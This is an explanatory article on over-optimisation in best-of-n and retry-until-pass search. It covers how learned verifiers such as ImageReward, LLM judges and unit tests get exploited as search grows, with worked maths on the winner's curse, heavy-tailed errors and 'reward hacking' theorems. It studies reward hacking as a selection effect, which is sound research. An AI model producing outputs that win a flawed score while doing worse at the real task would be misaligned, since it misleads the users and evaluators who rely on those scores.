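# Over-optimisation of proxy verifiers in search-based text and image generation

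## Searching for better outputs with an imperfect score

A generative text or image model can give a different result each time it runs. Users can exploit this variety without retraining the model by generating many candidates, rating each with an automatic score, and keeping the one that scores highest. This works as far as the score tracks what the user wants, and no automatic score tracks it perfectly. Researchers call it over-optimisation when more searching keeps raising the score while the outputs get worse.

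*Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a misleading score in a search. For the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples", Rawal and colleagues used several automatic scores in turn to choose among candidate images. ImageReward, a 2023 scoring model trained on human preferences, gave its highest score to an image with a banana in it. When they then rated every chosen image with ImageReward, the banana image scored far above the rest. This is unsurprising, since the search had picked that image for its ImageReward score, but anyone who read only the scores would have taken the one plainly wrong image for the best.

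This episode involves four things that need to be kept distinct. The generator, here the image model, produces the candidates. The verifier is the automatic score used to choose among them during the search. The evaluator assesses the chosen output afterwards, and may be another metric, a model acting as judge, or a person. True quality is what the user wants from the output (here, two apples and no banana), and the verifier only approximates it. ImageReward served as both verifier and evaluator in the banana case, so the evaluation repeated the verifier's mistake. For this reason, Rawal and colleagues recommend using different models for the two jobs. A separate evaluator still only approximates true quality, and even human preferences can miss what people care about, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* concedes.

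### Best-of-n on a sum and on a picture

The simplest search method, best-of-n, draws n candidates independently from the generator and returns the one with the highest verifier score. Earlier researchers called it reranking or rejection sampling. The search budget is the computation that goes into the candidates, which researchers measure in samples, model calls or seconds.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, ran best-of-n on school mathematics problems, with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as the generator. In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The problem asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's loads. David does 100 pounds and Raymond 200, so the answer is 100. The generator wrote 1,000 responses, and best-of-1,000 returned the one that the verifier scored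 highest. That response set out the problem in numbered steps and correctly found David's 100 pounds, but then halved David's load instead of Sarah's, which gave Raymond 50 pounds and a difference of 50. It also left out the final-answer line that the prompt required.

Another of their problems concerns a $100 loan at 2% interest a month, repaid after three months. A high-scoring response treated the monthly rate as a yearly one, also made an arithmetic error, and gave $105. A shorter response with the right answer, $106, scored low. Yu and colleagues attribute such cases to the verifier having learned in training that good answers are often long and carefully laid out, so it gives such answers high scores even when their reasoning is wrong.

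A language model produces different responses because it picks each next word partly at random. Most current image generators get their variety from random starting noise. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it makes a new image by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up over a series of steps. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that the calculations in these steps are deterministic. If no further noise is added along the way, the same prompt and starting noise always give the same picture. Some starting noises lead to better pictures than others, so it is worth searching for good ones.

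To apply best-of-n to the plate of apples, the user keeps the prompt fixed and draws, say, 64 starting noises, and the generator turns each into a finished picture. One plate may hold three apples, another two apples and a banana, and another exactly what the prompt describes. The verifier scores each picture, and the user receives only the one with the highest score. Ma and colleagues call this random search. It is the same procedure as in the laundry problem, with noises in place of word choices. Some samplers also inject fresh noise during the cleaning steps, and a search can range over those draws.

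### Where the scores come from

Checking 1,000 candidates by hand would defeat the purpose, so developers need a cheap stand-in for human judgement. One common kind is a reward model, which its developers train on preference data to give any output a numerical score. ImageReward shows how this works. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, showed annotators between four and nine images for the same prompt and had them rank the images from best to worst. Rankings for 8,878 prompts yielded 136,892 pairs in which one image beat another. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

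−log σ( f(T, better image) − f(T, worse image) ),

where T is the prompt, f is the score that the model assigns, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the better image's score pulls ahead of the worse one's. Nothing in the formula refers to apples, bananas or the word "without". The model can only pick up such things as far as they shaped the annotators' rankings of the images they happened to see.

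On prompts held back from training, ImageReward matched the human choice in 65% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance and 55% for an older score that measures how closely an image matches its text. Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another at almost exactly the same rate as ImageReward agreed with the human choice, so part of its shortfall reflects differences in taste. Still, a verifier about as reliable as one more annotator may be good at rejecting bad images but much less good at telling the best of several hundred from one that is attractive but wrong.

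The other common stand-in is an LLM judge, a language model (sometimes one that also reads images) prompted to score or compare outputs. It needs instructions but no preference data of its own. Ma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to evaluate images after the search was over. It rated each image from 0 to 100 on five criteria, including accuracy to the prompt and visual quality, and they averaged the ratings. Rawal and colleagues used a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as a verifier during the search. They instructed it to give a whole number from 0 to 10 for how well an image fits its prompt, or to choose the better match of two images. Because the same kind of model can fill either role, a finding that "an LLM judge preferred the result" is hard to interpret without knowing whether that judge also selected the result.

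### Inflation, plateau and decline

The verifier's score for the chosen output tends to rise with the search budget, simply because a larger pool of candidates has a higher maximum. True quality does not necessarily rise with it. The invented figures below show three systems with identical verifier scores.

| Candidates (n) | Verifier score | True quality, still rising | True quality, levelling off | True quality, falling |
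|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 60 | 55 | 56 | 57 |
| 16 | 68 | 59 | 59 | 60 |
| 64 | 75 | 62 | 60 | 58 |
| 256 | 81 | 64 | 60 | 53 |

Score inflation means that the verifier's score rises by more than true quality does, and all three systems show it. In the "still rising" column, the score rises by 31 points and true quality by only 14, but true quality does improve with every increase in budget. A plateau means that true quality has stopped improving. Beyond 64 candidates, the "levelling off" system uses more computation without making its outputs better or worse. Over-optimisation, shown in the last column, means that further search raises the verifier's score while true quality falls.

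Someone who sees only the verifier's column cannot tell these systems apart. Measuring true quality only at the smallest and largest search budgets is not enough either. In the last column, 256 candidates still beat a single one, 53 to 50, so comparing only those two would show a modest improvement and hide the better result at 16 candidates. Detecting over-optimisation requires measuring quality at several budgets with something other than the verifier.

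By that standard, the banana picture is only an example of a badly overrated output. Rawal and colleagues do not track how faithfully the chosen images followed that prompt as the pool grew, and a verifier that makes a glaring mistake on one prompt may still improve results on average. The evidence is stronger for the laundry problem because Yu and colleagues also counted correct answers across the whole test. With the reward model as verifier, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by 512 candidates, which is over-optimisation in the strict sense.

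The literature uses "reward hacking" more loosely, to mean a single response with an undeserved score, a decline in average quality, or both. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a fall in true reward beyond some threshold while the verifier's score keeps rising, which matches over-optimisation as described here. The paper also lists four courses that true quality can take under methods like best-of-n. It can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. A curve that flattens without turning down counts as steady improvement in this scheme, although the difference matters a good deal to someone paying for the computation.

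### From Goodhart's law to "verifier hacking"

The underlying idea comes from economics. Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", dates from 1996. *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book, a textbook on training models with human feedback, credits it to Hoskin.

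Language researchers were using learned scores to choose among outputs long before today's generators existed. *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing* (Collins, 2000) started with several analyses produced by a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. A second model then reordered them using features that the parser could not easily take into account. *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation* (Shen, Sarkar and Och, 2004) did the same for candidate translations and reported gains on BLEU, a metric that counts overlapping words and phrases between a translation and a human reference.

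The two lines of research came together when reward models became the usual scores. In 2022 OpenAI analysed best-of-n as a clean setting for measuring Goodhart's law. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) addressed the main obstacle, the expense of asking people to judge every output. They used a fixed "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality and selected outputs with a second reward model trained on its labels. Most later experiments on text draw on that design.

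Ma and colleagues introduced the term "verifier hacking" in 2025, by analogy with reward hacking in reinforcement learning. When they used image classifiers as verifiers to search for pictures of named classes of object, the selected pictures grew more and more alike. A classifier scores one picture at a time, so its score did not penalise similarity between pictures. The term therefore first described a loss of variety across a set of images, which can happen even when each image is good. Ma and colleagues then also applied it to searches in which one score rose at another's expense, and although it is a useful label for their findings, it is a poor synonym for over-optimisation.

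### Why a search can exploit a score when no weights change

Best-of-n can select outputs that exploit a verifier's flaws, even though it doesn't change the generator's weights (the numbers set by training) and the generator receives no signal from the verifier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the reward model in best-of-n as a reranker rather than a training objective, and lists among the method's advantages that it needs no extra training and works with almost any model. It also warns that picking the top score from a flawed reward model can make reward hacking worse.

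Selecting the highest-scoring output can make a rare error common. Suppose that one in every thousand responses to a prompt is wrong but scores higher than anything else the generator produces. A user who draws a single response will get such an error 0.1% of the time. Best-of-n returns one whenever it appears among the draws, which happens about 10% of the time with 100 draws and about 63% with 1,000, even though the generator is no more likely to make the error on any one draw. Researchers measure this shift with the KL divergence, which quantifies how far the distribution of selected outputs has moved from the generator's own.

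A search can only return what the generator could already produce, and Ma and colleagues argue that their selected images therefore stay within what the model has learned. This limit rules out some of the stranger results of training against a score, but it offers little protection against errors that generators make unprompted, such as a banana on the plate or a slip in the arithmetic.

Khalaf and colleagues compare the selected output to the winner of an auction, who has often bid the most because they overestimated the item's value. Yu and colleagues add that the overestimates may grow with the budget, because a reward model is fairly reliable on typical responses but larger pools contain more unusual ones, unlike anything in its training data. Larger pools also contain more excellent outputs, and which kind is selected depends on the verifier, the generator and the prompt. In October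 2026, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) still described when and why reward hacking sets in as "insufficiently understood".

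## How picking the top score favours the verifier's mistakes

Best-of-n only compares scores with one another, so it is easiest to analyse after replacing each score with a percentile. For a given prompt, an output's percentile, u, is the share of the generator's outputs that it outscores, so an output at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of them. If no two outputs tie, the percentile of a single random output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whether the verifier scores from −3 to 3 or from 0 to 100.

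### Where the winner sits in the ranking

The winner of n independent draws lies below percentile u only if all n draws do. Each draw does so with probability u, so the winner does so with probability u^n. The slope of this function, n·u^(n−1), is the winner's density. It gives the factor by which selection changes the likelihood of an output at percentile u, compared with a single draw. With four candidates the factor is 4u³, so an output at the very top becomes four times as likely, and one in the middle becomes half as likely.

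KL divergence condenses these factors into one number. It is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of the factor:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log( n·u^(n−1) ) du = log n − (n−1)/n

The log n term comes from the factor n in the density, and the rest comes from (n−1)·log u, because log u averages −1/n over the winners.

| Candidates (n) | Winner's average percentile, n/(n+1) | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% | KL divergence (natural logs) |
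|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 15% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 47% | 3.17 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 92% | 4.55 |

The KL formula is exact for continuous scores. Real generators have a finite number of outputs, and for them Beirami and colleagues prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) that the formula is an upper bound. This bound can be far above the true divergence. If a generator gives one of two answers equally often, selection can at most double the probability of the favoured answer, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, even with 256 candidates.

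KL divergence doesn't measure whether selection makes the outputs better or worse. It is the same for a verifier that ranks outputs perfectly as for one that ranks them exactly backwards. The outcome depends on the quality of the outputs the verifier ranks highest, and *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual tests of reward models barely examine those outputs. Those tests average over all kinds of outputs, while best-of-64 takes nearly half its winners from the top 1%.

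### Errors that do no harm

Let q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at percentile u. Weighting q by the winner's density gives the average quality that best-of-n delivers:

V(n) = ∫₀¹ q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

The verifier affects the result only through q, which depends only on how the verifier ranks the outputs, so some scoring errors are harmless. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a verifier whose score equals true quality plus a constant. This verifier gets every score wrong but still ranks the outputs correctly, so best-of-n picks the same output as it would with a perfect verifier. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, note that the same is true of any strictly increasing transformation of true quality. The constant in Wahi's example can also differ between prompts, because best-of-n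 only compares outputs for the same prompt.

### The winner's curse

Errors that vary from one output to the next distort the result, even if they cancel out on average. Suppose that every candidate has a true quality of 50 and the verifier scores each one at 60 or 40 with equal probability, so that its average score is correct. With two candidates, the winner scores 60 unless both score 40, which happens a quarter of the time, so the winner's average score is 55. With ten candidates, that average is almost exactly 60, although the winner's true quality is still 50.

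Picking the top score leads to the winner's curse, an effect seen in auctions that Khalaf and colleagues describe. The verifier overrates the winning outputs on average, even when it does not overrate the outputs as a whole.

The curse inflates the score, but it need not stop quality from rising. Suppose now that quality varies too, and that the score is the sum of quality and an independent error, both following a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). If σ_q and σ_e are their standard deviations, and we measure everything from its average, an output with score s has an expected quality of

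s · σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

When quality and verifier error have equal standard deviations, each accounts for half of a high score on average. If both standard deviations are 1, best-of-4 returns an output with an average score of 1.46 and an average quality of 0.73. With 16 candidates the figures are 2.50 and 1.25, and with 256 they are 4.00 and 2.00. The score overstates quality by more as candidates are added, but quality also rises. It rises more slowly with a noisier verifier. If the error has three times the standard deviation of quality, quality accounts for only a tenth of the score, though more candidates still help.

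This holds even if quality is not Gaussian. Gui and colleagues show that, with independent Gaussian error, expected quality rises with the score at a rate equal to the variance in quality among outputs with that score, divided by the error's variance. Variances are never negative, so expected quality cannot fall as the score rises. But further gains take many more candidates. In the example above, the first 16 candidates raise quality by 1.25, and the next 240 add only 0.75.

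### Heavy-tailed errors

The Gaussian result depends on how quickly large errors become rare, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains. In a bell curve, a value at least four standard deviations above average has less than a 1% chance of being five or more above it. When quality and error both follow bell curves, extreme values of either are so rare that a very high score most likely combines a fair amount of each. The probability that a heavy-tailed error exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. A very high score is then more likely to come from one enormous error than from moderate error and high quality together, so the very highest scores carry almost no information about quality.

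*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which grew out of the essay, turns this into two theorems. Both assume that error and quality are independent, and that only outputs scoring above a threshold are kept as the threshold rises without limit. This is similar to best-of-n with ever more candidates, but not identical. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently thinner tail, expected quality eventually returns to the generator's ordinary average.

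A hypothetical example shows the same pattern in best-of-n. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the verifier ranks outputs perfectly except for a glitch. Each output has a 1% chance, regardless of its quality, of getting a random score above all the normal ones. The average quality of the selected output rises from 0.50 with a single draw to 0.88 with 14 candidates, because pools that small rarely contain a glitched output. It then falls to 0.68 with 100 candidates and 0.50 with 500, when a glitched output is almost always selected.

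Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". One reader of the essay objected that the name is too strong, since the user ends up no worse off than without selection. The objection is fair for these theorems, but only because they assume independence.

Gui and colleagues analyse best-of-n for quality with an upper and a lower limit. With independent Gaussian errors, the selected output approaches the best possible quality as the number of candidates grows. With Laplace errors, whose tail falls off exponentially, quality levels off somewhere between the average and the best. With heavy-tailed errors, quality returns to the average, though the return can be very slow. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, they drew errors from Student's t-distribution, whose tail gets heavier as a parameter called its degrees of freedom gets smaller. With between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom,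 quality began to fall at every level of verifier accuracy they tried. With 30, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although their theory predicts that it would eventually fall there too.

It is unclear whether heavy tails explain the declines seen with real reward models. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly Gaussian. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but the scores they found were only modest. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that true quality, as measured by their gold reward model, falls under heavy selection, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend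 on quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

### When bad outputs attract the larger errors

There are general reasons to think that a verifier's error could depend on the output's quality. Another reader of the essay argued that proxies typically fail because they behave differently in unfamiliar situations. For example, smiles on human-looking faces are good evidence of happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike dummies.

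Even a small departure from independence can undo the Gaussian result. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For outputs within one standard deviation of the average, the verifier adds Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2. It scores all other outputs exactly right. This verifier is more accurate than one that adds the same error to everything, but it does worse under extreme selection. Only middling outputs can get lucky, so they take nearly all of the highest scores. Expected quality would have grown without limit if every output had received the same error, and here it ends up at 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, the overall average, but the error still favours the better of the middling outputs.)

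Gui and colleagues prove a more general result for Gaussian errors whose spread varies with quality. As n grows, best-of-n increasingly selects outputs from the quality level with the most variable scores. If that level is the lowest, best-of-n eventually does worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulated failures, the verifier still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* applies similar reasoning to questions with right and wrong answers. Its main example gives right answers Gaussian scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers Gaussian scores with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. Going from one candidate to two improves accuracy whenever a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, which here means that μ_c exceeds μ_w. With very many candidates, the means stop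 mattering and the group with the larger spread wins. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls if right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2·(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

Consider two verifiers that both give right answers a mean score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers a mean score of 0. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 for the first verifier and 1.25 for the second, n* is about 7 for the first and about 3,000 for the second. The formula gives only a rough scale, and accuracy does not peak exactly at n*. Still, a pairwise benchmark would barely separate the two verifiers, because they score the right answer above the wrong one in 71% and 73% of pairs.

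### A defect in the top 5%

A verifier can also be perfect on almost all outputs and still cause true quality to collapse. Suppose true quality equals u, the verifier's score percentile, up to the 95th percentile and is 0 above it, so the highest-scoring 5% of outputs are worthless. This verifier ranks 90% of random pairs correctly, compared with ImageReward's 65% agreement with human choices.

Only percentiles up to 0.95 contribute to the average quality:

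V(n) = ∫₀^0.95 u · n·u^(n−1) du = n/(n+1) · 0.95^(n+1)

The factor n/(n+1) reflects the benefit of choosing from a larger pool and approaches 1 as n grows. The factor 0.95^(n+1) is close to the probability that the pool contains no worthless outputs, and it approaches 0. Average quality is 0.451 for a single draw, peaks at 0.619 with four candidates and falls to 0.517 with ten. From 14 candidates on, best-of-n does worse than a single draw. With 50, average quality is only 0.072, even though the winner's average percentile has risen to 0.98.

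Smaller defects cause noticeable damage only in larger pools of candidates. Gui and colleagues show that, with n candidates, a defect in the top fraction δ of the ranking can change expected quality by at most n·δ times the range of quality, so it hardly matters until n approaches 1/δ. If only the top 0.1% of outputs were worthless, quality would peak at about 0.94 with 31 candidates and fall to 0.37 with 1,000. A developer who tested pools of up to 32 would see almost nothing but improvement. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the largest pool tested.

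### How many times quality can turn

Khalaf and colleagues give a theorem for selection methods with a single strength parameter, such as n. As the parameter increases, expected true quality, V(n) in this case, either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once. True quality need only be non-negative and bounded, but the selection method must meet two conditions. First, when the parameter increases, the ratio of the new density to the old one must always increase with the percentile u, which shifts probability towards higher percentiles. Second, the rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with the parameter must be continuous and increase with u. Best-of-n meets both conditions, since going from n₁ to a larger n₂ multiplies the density by (n₂/n₁)·u^(n₂−n₁), and the rate of change is 1/n + log u.

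This leaves the four courses mentioned earlier, which Khalaf and colleagues call monotonic improvement, reward hacking, reward grokking and immediate decline. Simple choices of q(u) produce each of them:

| Course | True quality at percentile u | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | u | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Gain, then loss | u up to 0.95, then 0 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
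| Loss, then gain | 1 − u up to 0.95, then 1 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Immediate loss | 1 − u | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem allows at most one turning point. Steady gain is one of the four courses it permits, so despite its title, the theorem does not imply that every imperfect verifier eventually makes outputs worse.

When quality rises and then falls, Khalaf and colleagues call the peak the hacking threshold. For the top-5% defect, setting the slope of V(n) to zero gives n(n+1) = −1/log 0.95, or n = 3.94, which matches the peak at four candidates. Their HedgeTune algorithm estimates the threshold numerically from outputs of known quality.

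The theorem is also too broad as stated. Suppose that true quality is 1 between the 60th and 90th percentiles and again above the 99.9th, and 0 everywhere else. Then

V(n) = 0.9^n − 0.6^n + 1 − 0.999^n

This rises to 0.53 with four candidates, falls to 0.05 with about 45, and climbs to 0.95 with 3,000. It changes direction twice, even though true quality is bounded and the method is ordinary best-of-n. The proof is wrong because it applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

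Gui and colleagues prove a sound version, in which V(n) has no more turning points than q(u). Khalaf and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds whenever true quality turns at most once as the verifier's percentile rises, as it does in all four rows of the table. Their method for telling the four courses apart also needs care, because it uses only the slope of q at the bottom and top of the ranking. With the top-5% defect, the slope is positive at the bottom and zero at the top, which counts as steady improvement under their criteria.

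### A small average error and a large loss

All of these results require some knowledge of the top of the ranking, but developers more often know only a verifier's average accuracy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much best-of-n can lose in that situation. They measure accuracy by the mean squared error, ε², the average squared difference between the verifier's score and true quality over the generator's outputs. They measure the loss as the shortfall in true quality compared with a better way of producing outputs, such as one that always returns the best answer.

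The upper limit on the shortfall has two parts. The first covers the risk that a small pool contains no good output, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The second, √(n·ε²), covers the verifier's average error among winners. The density n·u^(n−1) is never more than n, so selection makes no output more than n times as likely. The mean squared error among winners is therefore at most n times its ordinary value, ε², and the average error is at most the square root of that.

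Huang and colleagues also prove that the second part is not merely an artefact of the method of proof, by constructing cases in which best-of-n really does lose that much, up to a constant factor. One of their constructions needs only three possible outputs. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, on a scale where true quality runs from 0 to 1, it works as follows:

1. The generator produces a good output, with a true quality of 1, in 25% of draws. It produces a "trap" with probability 1/(2n), or 0.5%. Otherwise it produces a useless output with a quality of 0.
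2. The trap's true quality is 1 − √(n·ε²), or 0.9, but the verifier gives it the maximum score of 1.
3. The verifier slightly underrates the good output, at 0.986, and correctly gives the useless one 0.
4. The good output contributes 0.25 × 0.014² to the mean squared error, and the trap contributes 0.005 × 0.1². Each comes to about 0.00005, so the total is 0.0001, which is ε².
5. Best-of-100 returns the trap whenever the pool contains one, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. Each time, the user loses 0.1, so the average shortfall is about 0.04.

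The same construction works for larger pools of candidates. The bad output that the verifier overrates becomes rarer, so the verifier can overrate it by more without raising its average error.

| Candidates (n) | Probability of the trap in one draw | Trap's true quality | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 2,500 | 0.02% | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0 | 0.39 |

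The verifier's mean squared error is 0.0001 in every row. Increasing the number of candidates 25-fold, from 100 to 2,500, multiplies the shortfall by five, the square root of 25.

However, each row describes a different generator and verifier, so the table does not show what happens when one user keeps adding candidates. In the first case, that user would see quality peak at 0.988 with 22 candidates, drop to 0.96 with 100, and then settle towards 0.90. This over-optimisation is mild because the trap can never lower quality by more than 0.1. The construction shows that a low average error alone cannot guarantee that a large pool is safe.

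The average error can also overstate the harm a verifier does. A verifier that rates every output 0.2 too high does no harm, because it still ranks the outputs perfectly. Yet its mean squared error is 0.04, so with 25 or more candidates the limit √(n·ε²) allows a total loss of quality. Aminian and colleagues therefore measure error after converting both the verifier's scores and true quality to percentiles.

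Choosing n well does not fully solve the problem. Huang and colleagues show that, for any n, there are cases in which best-of-n falls short by about ε^(2/3), while the best possible method would fall short by only about ε. For ε = 0.01, that is roughly 0.05 against 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A large pool is needed to find rare good outputs, but it is also more likely to contain rare, badly overrated ones. Huang and colleagues propose a form of pessimistic selection that controls these two effects separately. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to the best possible result when the generator produces, reasonably often, every output that the ideal method would return, because a small pool is then enough.

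## Verifiers that accept or reject

Many verifiers accept or reject an output instead of giving it a numerical score. A unit test runs a program on a known input and checks the output, an answer checker checks only the final number, and a prompt-compliance check uses a model that reads images to judge whether a picture fits its prompt. The natural way to search with such a verifier is to draw one candidate at a time and return the first that passes. This method never compares passing candidates, so an incorrect output can't displace a correct one by getting a luckily high score, as it can in best-of-n with numerical scores.

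### The odds after a pass

For a given prompt, let q be the single-sample accuracy, the probability that one output is correct. The true positive rate, t, is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate, f, is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways:

- The verifier accepts a correct output, with probability a = q·t.
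- The verifier accepts a wrong output, with probability b = (1−q)·f.
- The verifier rejects the output, with probability 1 − a − b.

Someone who retries until a candidate passes ends up with a correct output with probability a/(a+b), whichever attempt it came from. In terms of odds,

a/b = q/(1−q) × t/f

The first factor is the odds that an output is correct before verification. The second is the verifier's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a correct output is to pass than a wrong one. A verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 has a ratio of 4.5. If q = 0.5, a pass raises the odds from 1:1 to 4.5:1, an accuracy of 0.82. If q = 0.1, a pass raises them from 1:9 to 1:2, an accuracy of only 0.33. The verifier is the same in both cases, but accuracy is lower in the second because the weaker generator produces nine wrong outputs for every correct one.

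With a limit of R attempts, the first acceptance comes at attempt k and is correct with probability (1−a−b)^(k−1)·a. Adding this up over the R attempts gives

accuracy = a/(a+b) × (1 − (1−a−b)^R)

if the user gets nothing when every attempt fails. Both Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, and Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derive this formula. For the verifier above, it gives:

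| Attempts allowed | Correct output, q = 0.5 | Wrong output, q = 0.5 | Correct output, q = 0.1 | Wrong output, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Unlimited | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

As attempts are added, accuracy approaches a ceiling and never falls. An extra attempt happens only when the verifier has rejected all earlier ones, so it can turn a failure into a success but cannot replace a correct output that has already passed. The same holds if the user falls back on a randomly chosen rejected output, provided t exceeds f, because rejected outputs are then correct less often than accepted ones.

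Unlimited retrying also differs from best-of-n in its KL divergence. It multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, 1/(a+b), so the divergence stops at log(1/(a+b)), which is 0.60 for the stronger generator here and 1.31 for the weaker one. With best-of-n and continuous scores, the divergence keeps growing with the logarithm of n.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive the same ceiling from the difference between the two rates. Retrying until the verifier accepts takes 1/(a+b) attempts on average and improves on a single sample by q(1−q)(t−f)/(a+b). For the weaker generator, this is 3.7 attempts and a gain of 0.23. They also study searches with a cap on how far the selected outputs may move from the generator's distribution, and compare each search with the best one under the same cap. As the cap loosens,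 the shortfall from the best search first grows, then may shrink if the verifier is accurate enough, and finally stays constant.

### Small budgets and large ones

Iyengar analyses a batch version, in which the user draws N candidates and picks one at random from those that pass. This has the same accuracy as taking the first candidate that passes. Two bounds describe how much the verifier's false positives matter.

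At small budgets, an imperfect verifier is nearly as good as one with the same true positive rate and no false positives. The two can give different results only if at least one wrong candidate passes the imperfect verifier, and the probability of that is at most N·f, where N is the number of candidates and f is the false positive rate. With four candidates and a false positive rate of 1%, false positives therefore lower accuracy by at most four percentage points.

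The second bound concerns large budgets. If the false positive rate is at least f₀ on every task, each extra candidate multiplies the largest possible gap to the ceiling by 1 − min(t, f₀). With t = 0.9 and f₀ = 0.2, at most about 1% of the ceiling remains to be gained after 20 candidates. If many tasks have false positive rates near zero, improvement can continue over many more candidates. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for CodeContests, a set of competition problems, and found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs on most tasks but many on a few.

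A strict filter can lower the success rate when very few attempts are allowed. Iyengar used a language model to accept or reject each proposed fix on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. With one attempt per bug, the filter cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them.

These formulas apply to one prompt at a time, and averages over prompts can mislead badly. In Iyengar's sample of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average success rate per attempt is 27%. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of the problems. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

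### Code whose tests miss errors

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Both come with a few tests per exercise, and other researchers later wrote much more thorough ones. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the standard of correctness. One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list. One generated program picked these out but converted decimals to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

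Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because their accuracy among passing programs was below GPT-4o's unfiltered accuracy. The models are now old, but the odds formula predicts the same pattern whenever a weak generator relies on tests that accept some wrong programs.

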